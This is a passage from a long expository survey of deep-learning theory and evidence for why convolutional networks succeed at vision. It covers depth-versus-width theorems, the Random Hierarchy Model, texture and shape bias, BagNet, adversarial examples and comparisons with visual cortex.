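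The argument is weakest where it moves from physical laws to pixels. Lin and colleagues concede that a simple distribution usually becomes complicated when some of its variables are unobserved, and that a transformation of local data need not be local. Both problems apply to photographs, which flatten a three-dimensional scene and omit everything behind the visible surfaces. Simple physics therefore makes simple image statistics plausible but does not guarantee them. The argument is also not specific to perception, since Lin and colleagues expected drawings, text and music to resemble the natural data that inspired them far more than they resemble random functions.

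### What a single hidden layer costs

A "no-flattening theorem" shows that flattening a deep network into a shallower one makes it less efficient. Multiplication is the clearest example. For any two numbers u and v, (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv, so 3 and 5 give 64 − 4 = 60, which is four times their product. A network can obtain squares from almost any smooth non-linear function, because a smooth curve looks like a parabola close to a point where it bends. Each square takes two units, one of them a mirror image that cancels the straight-line part of the curve, so four units can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy.

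To multiply 32 numbers, a deep network can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the 16 results in pairs, and so on for five rounds. That takes 31 multiplications at four units each, or 124 units. (Lin and colleagues give 160, apparently allowing five units for each of the 32 numbers.) A network with one hidden layer needs one unit for every way of putting a plus or minus sign in front of each number, so that the unwanted terms cancel and leave only the product. That comes to 2^32, or 4,294,967,296 units, and Lin and colleagues proved that no network with a single hidden layer can do it with fewer.

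The number of units a shallow network needs depends heavily on the task. If the 32 inputs are bits, their product is 1 exactly when they add up to 32, and a single unit can check that. Recognising a cat presumably doesn't require multiplying all the pixels together. The theorem proves that depth can save an exponential number of units, but it doesn't establish whether depth does so for photographs.

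Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, identified a broad class of functions for which depth helps. Their standard picture is a function of eight inputs, built from functions of two:

```
                  h3
            /            \
        h21                h22
       /    \             /    \
    h11      h12       h13      h14
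    /  \     /  \      /  \     /  \
   x1  x2   x3  x4    x5  x6   x7  x8
```

Suppose a network must approximate such a function to within an error ε, and let r be the number of derivatives the function has, which measures its smoothness. With n inputs, a shallow network needs on the order of ε^(−n/r) units, while a deep network with the same tree structure as the function needs on the order of (n − 1)·ε^(−2/r). For ε = 0.1 and r = 1, and ignoring constants, the shallow network needs 100 million units for eight inputs and the deep one needs 700. For sixteen inputs, the shallow network needs 10^16 units and the deep one needs 1,500.

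The deep network does better because it only has to approximate functions of two variables. Each of these needs a network of the same size however large n is, and the tree contains n − 1 of them. Errors at the bottom of the tree travel upwards, but smooth functions magnify them only by a bounded factor. The size given for the shallow network is a worst case over all functions of the given smoothness, since its architecture cannot use the tree structure. Researchers have also proved exponential gaps between deep and shallow networks for particular tree-shaped functions.

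The theorem doesn't require h11 and h12 to be the same function, so it doesn't depend on weight sharing. Poggio and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with two five-layer convolutional networks, one with shared weights and one with separate weights at every position. Both clearly outperformed fully connected networks. But the researchers also shifted the training images at random, which can teach a network some of what weight sharing builds in.

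The class of functions is enormous. According to Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, it includes everything a computer can calculate in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. Such a calculation is equivalent to a circuit with a manageable number of gates, each with only a few inputs. Sorting a list and checking a formal proof both qualify. If "built from parts" means only this, the second premise of the matching explanation is true of images and of almost everything else. Images would be special only if their parts combined neighbouring inputs, as in Poggio's tree, whereas the gates of a general circuit can connect inputs that are far apart.

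### A model of data built from parts

The theorems so far count units. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, wanted to count training examples, and devised a recipe for artificial data called the **Random Hierarchy Model**:

1. Pick one of n_c classes at random.
2. Replace the class with a string of s high-level features. Each class has m such strings, and the recipe picks one of them at random.
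3. Replace each of these features with a string of s lower-level features, again picking one of m possibilities.
4. Stop after L rounds of replacement. The learner sees the final string of s^L symbols and the class, but nothing in between.

Cagnetta and colleagues call the m alternatives **synonyms**. Petrini (2023) explains in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks by Learning Invariant Representations* that each feature of a dog in an image, from its head down to simple textures and edges, can take several equivalent forms. A pointed ear and a floppy ear, for instance, are both ears. Cagnetta and colleagues draw the replacement rules at random once and keep them fixed for the whole task. No string can stand for two different features, so every input has exactly one correct class.

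With m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, each input has eight symbols and the same tree shape as Poggio's function. If there are also four classes and four symbols at every level, all 4^8 = 65,536 possible strings can occur. In the experiments, fully connected networks with one hidden layer needed a substantial share of all possible inputs to learn such tasks, while deep networks needed about n_c·m^L examples, or m^L per class.

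| Levels (L) | Symbols per input | Deep network: examples per class (m^L) | All possible inputs (m^(s^L)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 4,294,967,296 |

An extra level multiplies the first number by four and squares the second. Here the deep network needs a number of examples per class equal to the square of the input's length, so it avoids the curse of dimensionality.

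The evidence for the deep networks is good. As training examples were added, their error stayed near chance and then fell steeply. The number of examples needed to bring it below a tenth of the chance level closely followed n_c·m^L across many versions of the task. The formula is exact only in the limit of large m, so the figures in the table are illustrations of how the number of examples needed grows, not precise predictions. The evidence for the shallow networks is weaker because Cagnetta and colleagues measured them only on inputs of four symbols, so the 4.3 billion is an extrapolation.

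Most of these experiments used CNNs, but fully connected networks with more than L layers gave similar results. So on this task, a deep network can escape the curse of dimensionality without built-in knowledge of which symbols are neighbours. This counts against the necessity reading, at least if the necessary bias is supposed to be convolution. But depth wasn't sufficient. In "lazy" training, where the weights hardly move from their starting values, deep networks failed even when their architecture matched the tree exactly. They succeeded only when training could change their internal features, so part of the relevant bias lies in the training procedure.

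### How a network finds synonyms

The network can use the labels to work out which strings are synonyms without being told. Suppose the pairs AB and CD both stand for an ear. Each pair is connected with the class only through the ear, so in any given position both must occur equally often with each class. If 40% of the inputs that begin with AB are cats, so are 40% of those that begin with CD. A pair that stands for a wheel will almost certainly have a different percentage, because the rules are random. Counting how often each pair occurs with each class is therefore enough to sort the pairs into groups of synonyms.

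Chance variation in a small sample can hide the differences in these percentages because they are small. If there are v symbols at each level, the typical difference between pairs that are not synonyms, relative to the average, is about √(mv/m^L). The sampling error with P training examples is about √(n_c·mv/P). The two are equal when P = n_c·m^L, which is also the number of examples at which the deep networks began to succeed. Each additional level weakens the link between a pair of symbols and the class by a factor of √m, so the learner needs m times as many examples to detect it.

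Once a network treats AB and CD as the same, an input of eight symbols becomes one of four features. Repeating the process leaves two features and then the class. To see whether trained CNNs do this, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's output changed. The second layer became insensitive to the swaps at about n_c·m^L training examples, across all task settings. In a simplified network that sees only one patch, they showed that a single step of gradient descent can produce this insensitivity.

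Weight sharing did not change the number of examples needed in that simplified setting. Averaging over all positions reduces the sampling error, but it weakens the correlations by the same factor. In the theorems about locality and weight sharing, a CNN gained a great deal from seeing one pattern in many places because the pattern had the same meaning wherever it appeared. But in the Random Hierarchy Model, a pair's link to the class differs from one position to the next.

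The researchers then removed the correlations by constructing tasks that keep the hierarchy but in which every low-level string appears equally often with every class. CNNs of the right depth stayed close to chance on these tasks, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The simplest task of this kind is parity, the odd-or-even problem on which Malach and Shalev-Shwartz showed that gradient descent can get stuck. A hierarchy alone is therefore not enough to make a task learnable. The small parts must also carry some information about the answer before the learner knows how to combine them.

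### From "can represent" to "can learn"

Theoretical work on other hierarchical functions supports the same conclusion. *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (2025) studies tree-shaped functions with independent inputs. If the function at every node is far from linear, slightly corrupting the inputs makes the output unpredictable, and this effect grows exponentially with depth. Fully connected networks trained by gradient descent therefore need very many examples to learn such functions.

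In an earlier paper, *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (2019), Malach and Shalev-Shwartz studied data with a fractal structure, which has coarse features and ever finer details. They argued that the worse a shallow network approximates such data, the harder it is to train a deep network on them by gradient descent. Training can start from the coarse features if they already give a rough answer, but it has no such starting point when all the information is in the finest details. This is a serious objection to using no-flattening theorems to explain deep learning's success, since the functions that are impossible for shallow networks tend to be ones that deep networks can represent but not learn. The paper also observed that shallower networks usually do well on real data, only somewhat worse than deep ones.

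Danhofer and colleagues also point to a more general obstacle. A 1986 result shows that if one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography assumes, no efficient algorithm can learn every function computed by a circuit of manageable size. A deep network can represent an encryption scheme compactly, but we cannot expect it to learn the scheme from examples of its output. Proofs that a network can learn efficiently must therefore rely on further assumptions about the data.

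*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, January 2026) proves that a convolutional network with L layers can learn a Random Hierarchy Model by gradient descent from roughly m^L examples, in a polynomial number of steps. This confirms the estimate for deep networks, apart from factors that grow much more slowly than m^L. The network is trained only on inputs and labels, without access to the intermediate features.

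The proof assumes that in the data every feature has the same number of synonyms, no string is ambiguous, and no possible string is too rare. It also assumes that strings that are not synonyms differ detectably in how often they accompany each class. Ren and colleagues showed that randomly drawn rules very probably meet this last condition, at least when the numbers of symbols, synonyms and branches grow slowly with the length of the input.

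The network and its training are less realistic. The proof assumes that the branching number s is known, so the network can be built with patches that match the true groups of symbols. The layers are trained one at a time, from the bottom up, each to predict the class directly from a single patch. Each layer applies a fixed random transformation and then a linear map, and only the linear map is trained. Training each layer is therefore an ordinary regression problem with one best solution, which gradient descent is certain to approach. The proof does not cover the usual practice of training all layers together.

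The layer-by-layer approach does make the mechanism easy to follow. The bottom layer learns to output estimated class probabilities for each string. Synonyms have the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same output, and the next layer can treat that output as if it were the hidden feature. The main difficulty was showing that the small errors at each stage do not build up across layers.

Ren and colleagues did not prove that shallow networks fail on the same data. The only support for that claim is still heuristic arguments and the small experiments of 2023. They also did not prove that a network needs convolution, because their proof covers one architecture that works and does not rule out others.

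Other results suggest that neither a matched architecture nor the usual training method is essential. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) contains a proof that residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the one below, can learn hierarchies of labels. Each example has many labels, some for simple features such as wheels and windows and others for things composed of them, and neither the network nor the training method uses any information about which labels depend on which. The labels for simple features help the network learn the others, and the Random Hierarchy Model has no such intermediate labels. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) cites an experiment in which a network trained without backpropagation learned a Random Hierarchy Model from about as many examples as a network trained with it, again on the order of m^L.

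### Do photographs have such a hierarchy?

Objects in photographs are visibly made of parts, as a cat has a head and a head has ears, but it is much harder to show that the statistics of photographs behave like those of the Random Hierarchy Model. Cagnetta and colleagues made a rough check on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. If images have three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature, the model's estimate of the training examples needed, n_c·m^L, is between about 1,000 and 30,000, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But the researchers chose these values because they seemed reasonable, without measuring them. With four levels and 15 synonyms, the estimate would have been about 500,000. Because the estimate can vary so widely, its agreement with real networks is weak evidence that photographs fit the model.

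A better test uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) added varying amounts of noise to ImageNet photographs and used a diffusion model to remove it. A little noise changed only details, such as a leopard's eyes, but enough noise turned the leopard into something else.

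For this experiment, the Random Hierarchy Model predicts that if the rules allow only a small fraction of the possible strings, a damaged symbol can be corrected from the symbols around it, much as a reader can correct a misspelt word. Below a certain level of noise, these corrections preserve the class. Just above it, errors spread from level to level and the class can't be predicted better than chance, although many low-level features survive. For a deep hierarchy, this sudden change occurs when s·f is less than 1, where f = m/v^(s−1) is the fraction of strings in use. With 32 symbols, eight synonyms and pairs of features, f is 1/4 and s·f is 1/2, so the change occurs. In the four-symbol example above, every string is allowed, so errors can't be corrected this way and the class is not protected.

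The results on photographs matched the prediction. Sclocchi and colleagues fed 10,000 originals and their regenerated versions into a trained CNN and compared its activity layer by layer. When the noising process was about half complete, the similarity of the final category scores fell sharply, while similarity in the early layers fell gradually. Beyond that point, the early layers were the most similar, so the new image kept small features of the old one. The leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and the shape of a car's headlights reappeared in the armrests of a sofa. This contradicts an earlier claim that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features.

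The measurement may be circular. Sclocchi and colleagues used the layers of a CNN as a stand-in for the levels of the hierarchy, and the network that removed the noise was also convolutional and hierarchical. Using such networks might make any data look hierarchical. Repeating the measurement with other CNNs gave the same pattern, but that does not fully answer the objection.

A follow-up experiment partly answers it. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) looked at where in an image the changes occurred. If a hidden feature such as "head" changes, everything that belongs to it should change together as a block, and these blocks should be largest at the noise level where the class flips. The team divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and described the patches with a vision transformer instead of a CNN.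 The changes were most strongly linked 60 to 70% of the way through the noising process, which is where the class changed.

They also calculated what would happen with data that are correlated across space but have no hierarchy. In that case, the linked regions keep growing until the noise reaches its maximum, so similarity between neighbouring pixels alone doesn't explain the peak in the middle. This is probably the best evidence that photographs have a hierarchy in the relevant sense, though the researchers describe the agreement for images as qualitative and note that quantitative measurements of such structure are scarce. The diffusion model for images was still a convolutional network.

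Even if photographs are hierarchical, they may not form a neat tree. Studies that break images into patterns at different scales have found connections that a tree does not allow, although this could result from the choice of patterns. The Random Hierarchy Model also leaves out much of what makes vision difficult. Its features always appear in the same places and never hide one another, and there is no background. A later, sparse version lets the features move.

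### The same model describes grammar

The Random Hierarchy Model is a context-free grammar, a kind of grammar that linguists developed to describe how sentences divide into phrases and phrases into words. Cagnetta and colleagues designed it with both images and language in mind. In the follow-up experiment, Sclocchi and colleagues also masked words in Wikipedia text and used a language diffusion model to fill them in. When they masked a few words, isolated words changed. At about 60% masking, whole clusters changed together, with links extending over seven or eight tokens (words or pieces of words). The links became shorter again with more masking, so text shows the same peak as photographs.

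If deep networks do well at vision because images are built from parts, they should also do well at anything with a grammar, including computer code and algebraic expressions. Hierarchy therefore cannot explain why they would succeed at vision and speech in particular.

The theory suggests that tasks could also differ in whether a single part of the input gives any evidence about the answer. A pointed ear makes it more likely that a photograph shows a cat, even to a learner that knows nothing else about cats. But knowing one bit of a long string doesn't help a learner predict parity, which is whether the string contains an odd or even number of ones. Tasks like parity, including some symbolic problems, are hard for gradient descent when the learner sees only questions and answers. Danhofer and colleagues show that any efficiently computable function becomes learnable if there are also training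 examples for each of the simple steps that compose it. For parity, these examples would give the running result after every bit, so the learner would only have to combine two bits at a time.

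## What trained vision networks represent

A network could classify photographs well without building objects up from parts. If cats were the only animals in the training set with a certain kind of fur, detecting patches of that fur would be enough to identify them. Deep networks can learn a hierarchy from artificial data, and some evidence suggests that photographs contain one. But the matching explanation also requires that networks trained on photographs use that hierarchy. Researchers have tested this by examining what individual units respond to and which changes to an image alter its classification.

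### Making features visible

The first layer of a CNN is easy to interpret because its weights apply directly to pixels, so researchers can display each filter as a small picture. The weights of deeper units apply to the outputs of other units, so displaying them reveals very little. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, solved this problem by running a trained network backwards. They kept one activation that a photograph had produced, set all the others in that layer to zero, and worked back towards the pixels. At each layer, they returned every pooled maximum to the position it came from, replaced negative numbers with zero, and applied the layer's filters in flipped form. The result is a picture of whatever in the photograph activated the unit.

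Their network was an eight-layer CNN similar to AlexNet. For a random selection of features, they looked at the nine strongest activations across the ImageNet validation images. Second-layer features responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer features responded to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. Fourth-layer features responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer features to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs in various poses. This is close to the sequence of edges, motifs, parts and objects that LeCun and colleagues described. The photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer feature seemed to have little in common, but the visualisation showed that the feature was responding to the grass behind the objects.

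Zeiler and Fergus also covered parts of each image with a grey square and recorded how the network's output changed. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In another test, they hid the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in five photographs of dogs. This changed the fifth layer's features more consistently than hiding random regions did, so the network seems to have represented the five left eyes somewhat similarly. However, five dogs are a very small sample, and the difference had almost disappeared by the seventh layer.

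A unit's strongest activations may also be unrepresentative. A unit that responds most strongly to dogs' faces might respond weakly to many unrelated things, and those weak responses could matter more in total. Researchers have to study a unit's whole range of behaviour to claim that it detects something.

### A curve detector

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied individual units of InceptionV1, a CNN trained on ImageNet. One of their tools was **feature visualisation**, which adjusts an image's pixels by gradient ascent to maximise a chosen unit's response. Everything in the picture is there because it increased the response, so the method provides causal evidence that a collection of photographs cannot.

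The most thoroughly studied units in trained vision networks respond to curves. *Curve Detectors*, by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, concentrates on a single unit, 3b:379. Feature visualisation always produced curves in the same orientation, even when the researchers rewarded variety. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to each. Nearly all the images with the strongest responses contained the right kind of curve.

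Weak responses were much more common and harder to classify. When the researchers weighted each response by its strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the unit's total activity. Some of the rest came from subtle curves that Cammarata had missed, and some may have been misfires. Artificial drawings gave a clearer result, with simple curves in the preferred orientation producing responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference. As a curve rotated away from that orientation, the response faded and a neighbouring unit responded instead. Together, the curve detectors cover nearly every orientation.

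The weights show how the network builds this detector. An earlier layer contains simpler curve detectors, each connected to 3b:379 by a 5 by 5 grid of weights. For an early detector with a similar orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so the unit responds when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights and suppress the response. Later layers combine the finished curve detectors into detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested this account in *Curve Circuits* (2021) by building an artificial network by hand from the same principles. Its curve units responded much like the originals across a range of sizes and orientations.

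Larger features can follow the same pattern. One unit in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining windows at the top of its receptive field with wheels at the bottom. The network also has separate pathways for dogs' heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other over several layers before later units combine them. The two directions resemble synonyms in the Random Hierarchy Model. Olah and colleagues point out that the network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, but it learned their arrangement.

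These are the best examples of hierarchical composition inside a vision network, but they don't show how much of the network's accuracy depends on such features. Olah and colleagues also found **polysemantic** units, which respond to several unrelated things. One responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The layer after the car detector spreads the car signal over units that mainly detect dogs. This is called **superposition**, and it allows a network to store more features than it has units. The researchers found curve detectors in several other CNNs, but described their evidence that different networks learn the same features as anecdotal.

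### Tolerance to small distortions

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after being stretched slightly. Mathematicians call such a smooth, reversible deformation a diffeomorphism. One theory of deep learning holds that networks escape the curse of dimensionality by becoming insensitive to these deformations during training. But trained networks can be quite sensitive to them, as Azulay and Weiss showed for small shifts, and that sensitivity alone predicts accuracy poorly.

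Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, compared a network's sensitivity to deformation with its sensitivity to random noise. If f(x) is the network's output for an image x, τx is the deformed image and η is noise, their measure is

R = median of ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / median of ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²

The deformations typically move the contents of the image by about one pixel, and the noise is scaled to change the pixel values by the same total amount. For example, if deformation changes the output by 0.02 and noise changes it by 0.5, R is 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. A network with R = 1 is equally sensitive to deformation and noise.

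Before training, R was close to 1 even for the best CNN architectures, so convolution alone doesn't provide this tolerance. After training on standard image collections, R usually fell to between 0.01 and 0.1 for these architectures, but it rose for a fully connected network. An early CNN with only two convolutional layers reached about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other collections. Removing the usual shifted and flipped training images had only a mild effect. The better architectures therefore seem to make tolerance easier to learn from the photographs, which supports the data-saving reading.

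Petrini and colleagues then trained 15 architectures on CIFAR-10 and found that test error was approximately 0.2√R, so a network with an R of 0.01 would have about half the error of one with an R of 0.04 (2% rather than 4%). The correlation between the logarithms of R and test error was 0.97, much stronger than the link between error and depth. But the study doesn't show that lowering R reduces error, because something else could improve both. For instance, when the researchers pretrained one architecture on ImageNet, both its accuracy and tolerance improved.

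R falls partly because networks trained on more images unexpectedly became more sensitive to noise, while their sensitivity to deformation rose in some cases and fell in others. Petrini and colleagues suggest that an accurate classifier needs outputs that change steeply near the boundary between two categories. A network that is largely insensitive to deformations can learn these boundaries from fewer examples, since it can treat many slightly different pictures as the same.

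### Why tolerance and hierarchy might go together

In the basic Random Hierarchy Model, every feature has a fixed position, so the model can't explain tolerance to movement. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, added blank symbols to create the **Sparse Random Hierarchy Model**. Each time a feature is replaced with lower-level features, each new feature is placed at random among s₀ blanks. If each feature is replaced with two others, each with one blank, then after three levels the input has 64 symbols, only eight of which carry information. Moving those eight slightly doesn't change the class, just as a simple drawing of a dog still shows a dog if its lines move a little.

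The blanks make the task harder to learn, but weight sharing greatly reduces the added difficulty. Ignoring constants, they multiply the number of examples a locally connected network needs by (s₀ + 1)^L, where s₀ is the number of blanks per feature and L is the number of levels. For a CNN, which shares weights, the factor is (s₀ + 1)² for any L. With one blank per feature and five levels, the locally connected network needs 32 times as many examples and the CNN needs 4 times as many. Weight sharing made no difference in the simplified analysis of the basic model, so it helps here because features can move. Tomasini and Wyart found the CNN's formula by experiment and could not explain why the exponent is 2.

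The sparse version of the model could explain why tolerance accompanies accuracy. As in the basic model, the network can recognise synonyms by their shared statistical relationship with the class. In the sparse version, shifted copies of a feature share that relationship too, so a network that groups patterns by it becomes insensitive to differences in form and position at the same time. In the experiments, sensitivity to shifts, sensitivity to synonyms and test error all fell at about the same number of training examples.

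This was true even of fully connected networks, although Petrini and colleagues had found no such tolerance in those trained on photographs. The two results are compatible if fully connected networks can learn the tolerance but need far more photographs than CIFAR-10 contains. The larger gap is that Tomasini and Wyart could test their explanation only on artificial data, because nobody had a way to swap synonyms in real photographs. They suggested using diffusion models to make the swaps.

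### Recognition from small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNet, a network that cannot combine parts into large objects. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 filters with single-pixel ones, so that each final unit receives information from only a small patch of the image. BagNet scores every patch separately for each of the 1,000 categories and averages the scores, so it has no information about how the patches are arranged. Five bicycle wheels scattered over an image would give it more evidence of a bicycle than a normal photograph of one.

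BagNet matched AlexNet using patches of 17 by 17 pixels, about 0.6% of the image's area. Its top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels, was 80.5%. Patches of 33 by 33 pixels raised this to 87.6%. Some of the evidence it used had little to do with the object. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding up their catch.

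BagNet is a serious problem for the claim that the success of 2012 depended on a hierarchy extending from edges to whole objects, because it did equally well without the upper levels of that hierarchy. It is less of a problem for explanations based on locality, weight sharing and depth, because it has all three and can still build features of some complexity inside a 33-pixel patch.

VGG-16, an ordinary CNN, appears to work in much the same way. Its category scores had a correlation of 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with an algorithm that preserves local texture but destroys the overall arrangement, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the images very hard to recognise. But deeper and more accurate networks combined information over longer distances than VGG-16 did. An unmodified ResNet-50 scores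 92.9%, making over 40% fewer errors than the best BagNet. Small patches can account for most of the accuracy on ImageNet, but not for ResNet-50's improvement over the BagNets.

### Texture against shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and four CNNs 1,280 images in which shape and texture indicated different categories. They made the images by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another. The best-known example has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. When people chose either the shape category or the texture category, they chose shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

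The researchers then repainted the whole of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for telling the categories apart. After training on these images, the same ResNet-50 architecture chose shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore comes from ImageNet, where local texture is enough to classify many of the photographs, rather than from convolution itself. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored only 10.0% in top-5 accuracy on the repainted images, compared with 70.0% on the originals. ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the repainted images, so CNNs can evidently learn larger structures when local texture isn't enough.

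Learning shape had practical benefits. A ResNet-50 trained on both the original photographs and the repainted images, then fine-tuned on the photographs, gained only 0.6 points of top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, but its score on a standard measure of locating objects rose from 70.7 to 75.1. Training on the repainted images also made the network more robust to most kinds of distortion.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original diagnosis of texture bias and identifies three flaws in the cue-conflict test. The "textures" also contained colours and pieces of shape. They covered the background as well as the object, which favours texture in any network that adds up evidence from the whole image. And people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape. A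 network can also prefer one cue when two conflict without depending on it in normal photographs.

Burgert and colleagues measured how much networks depend on each cue by weakening one cue at a time. They cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture but different training procedures, and CLIP is a vision transformer trained to match images with captions.

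| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

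Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, not texture. Their evidence for local shape is good, but comparing the columns with each other is risky because the alterations differed in strength. By their own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Comparisons within a column are safer. When texture was reduced, ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy, while people lost about a fiftieth of theirs. The network therefore depended on texture more than people do, though it may not have been biased towards texture in any absolute sense.

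The results also fit those for BagNet better than the dispute suggests. Each piece in the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling them breaks up nearly all 33 by 33 pixel patches. A network that recognised objects from patches of that size would do badly on this test, as the older ResNet-50 did. "Texture" and "local shape" partly refer to the same small patterns, and both differ from a complete outline.

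Newer networks are considerably closer to people. Modern training more than doubled ResNet-50's score under local disruption without changing its architecture, and CLIP was within a point of the human score. The vision transformer did about as well as the modern ResNet-50, so attention doesn't automatically make a network more sensitive to shape. EfficientNet, though also a recent design, did not improve and kept only 24.0% of its accuracy. Some of the gains may come from training methods that alter images much as the test does. The study predates the models of 2026.

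The cues a network relies on also vary with the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on different kinds of images, it relied more on texture for satellite and aerial photographs and more on colour for medical images. Networks with the same convolutional biases can therefore learn quite different solutions, depending largely on the training data.

### Adversarial examples

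An **adversarial example** is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but in a way that makes a network misclassify it. To make one, an attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's score for a wrong category, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that score. Adversarial examples seem hard to reconcile with the idea that networks recognize objects by their parts, because a dog that the network now labels "cat" still has a dog's ears, legs and snout.

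*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that a network fooled by an adversarial example is responding to real information that people cannot perceive. The paper calls a pattern useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a tiny change to the image can reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards any useful pattern, so it does not favor ears over a faint pattern that predicts "cat" equally well.

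"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) tested whether networks can learn from image patterns that people don't notice. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, the researchers picked a new category at random, altered the image imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it to that category, and used the category as its label. A person might see a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of normal test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so that all dogs might become cats. This made the visible content systematically misleading, yet the new network still scored 43.7%. The imperceptible changes must have contained patterns that also help to classify normal photographs.

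*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that these patterns are useful for prediction, not products of overfitting. It also cites an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels computers would give to many adversarial images. Some of the patterns may therefore not be entirely alien to human vision.

Non-robust features do not fully explain adversarial examples, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. The computer scientist Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples without patterns that a new network could learn from. Gorton and Lewis propose another cause in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). In superposition, a network stores many features in few units, so each feature slightly activates others, and an attacker can add up many of these small effects. In toy networks that squeezed 100 features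 into 20 units, more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced superposition. Experiments on a real CNN gave indirect evidence that training against attacks reduces superposition, but the researchers had no way to test whether more superposition makes attacks more effective. They noted that there was still no consensus about the mechanism.

On either account, a network can build objects from parts and still be easy to fool. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can alter the responses of InceptionV1's curve detectors by several standard deviations. But the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues weaken a common version of the third premise, that deep networks favour the parts and shapes people recognise. The networks favour any local pattern that predicts the label, whether or not it belongs to a meaningful part.

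### Comparisons with visual cortex

Poldrack's other evidence for the matching explanation was that activity inside CNNs resembles activity in monkeys' visual cortex. In the standard comparison, researchers show the same images to an animal and a network. For each recorded neuron, they use regression to find a weighted combination of the network's units that reproduces the neuron's response, then test that combination on new images.

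*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2014) is the most influential comparison of trained vision networks with the brain. Networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to predict neural responses better in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's system for recognising objects. The best network's top layer predicted this area well, and its intermediate layers predicted an earlier area called V4. The layers matched the order of the brain areas even though nobody had trained the network to imitate neurons.

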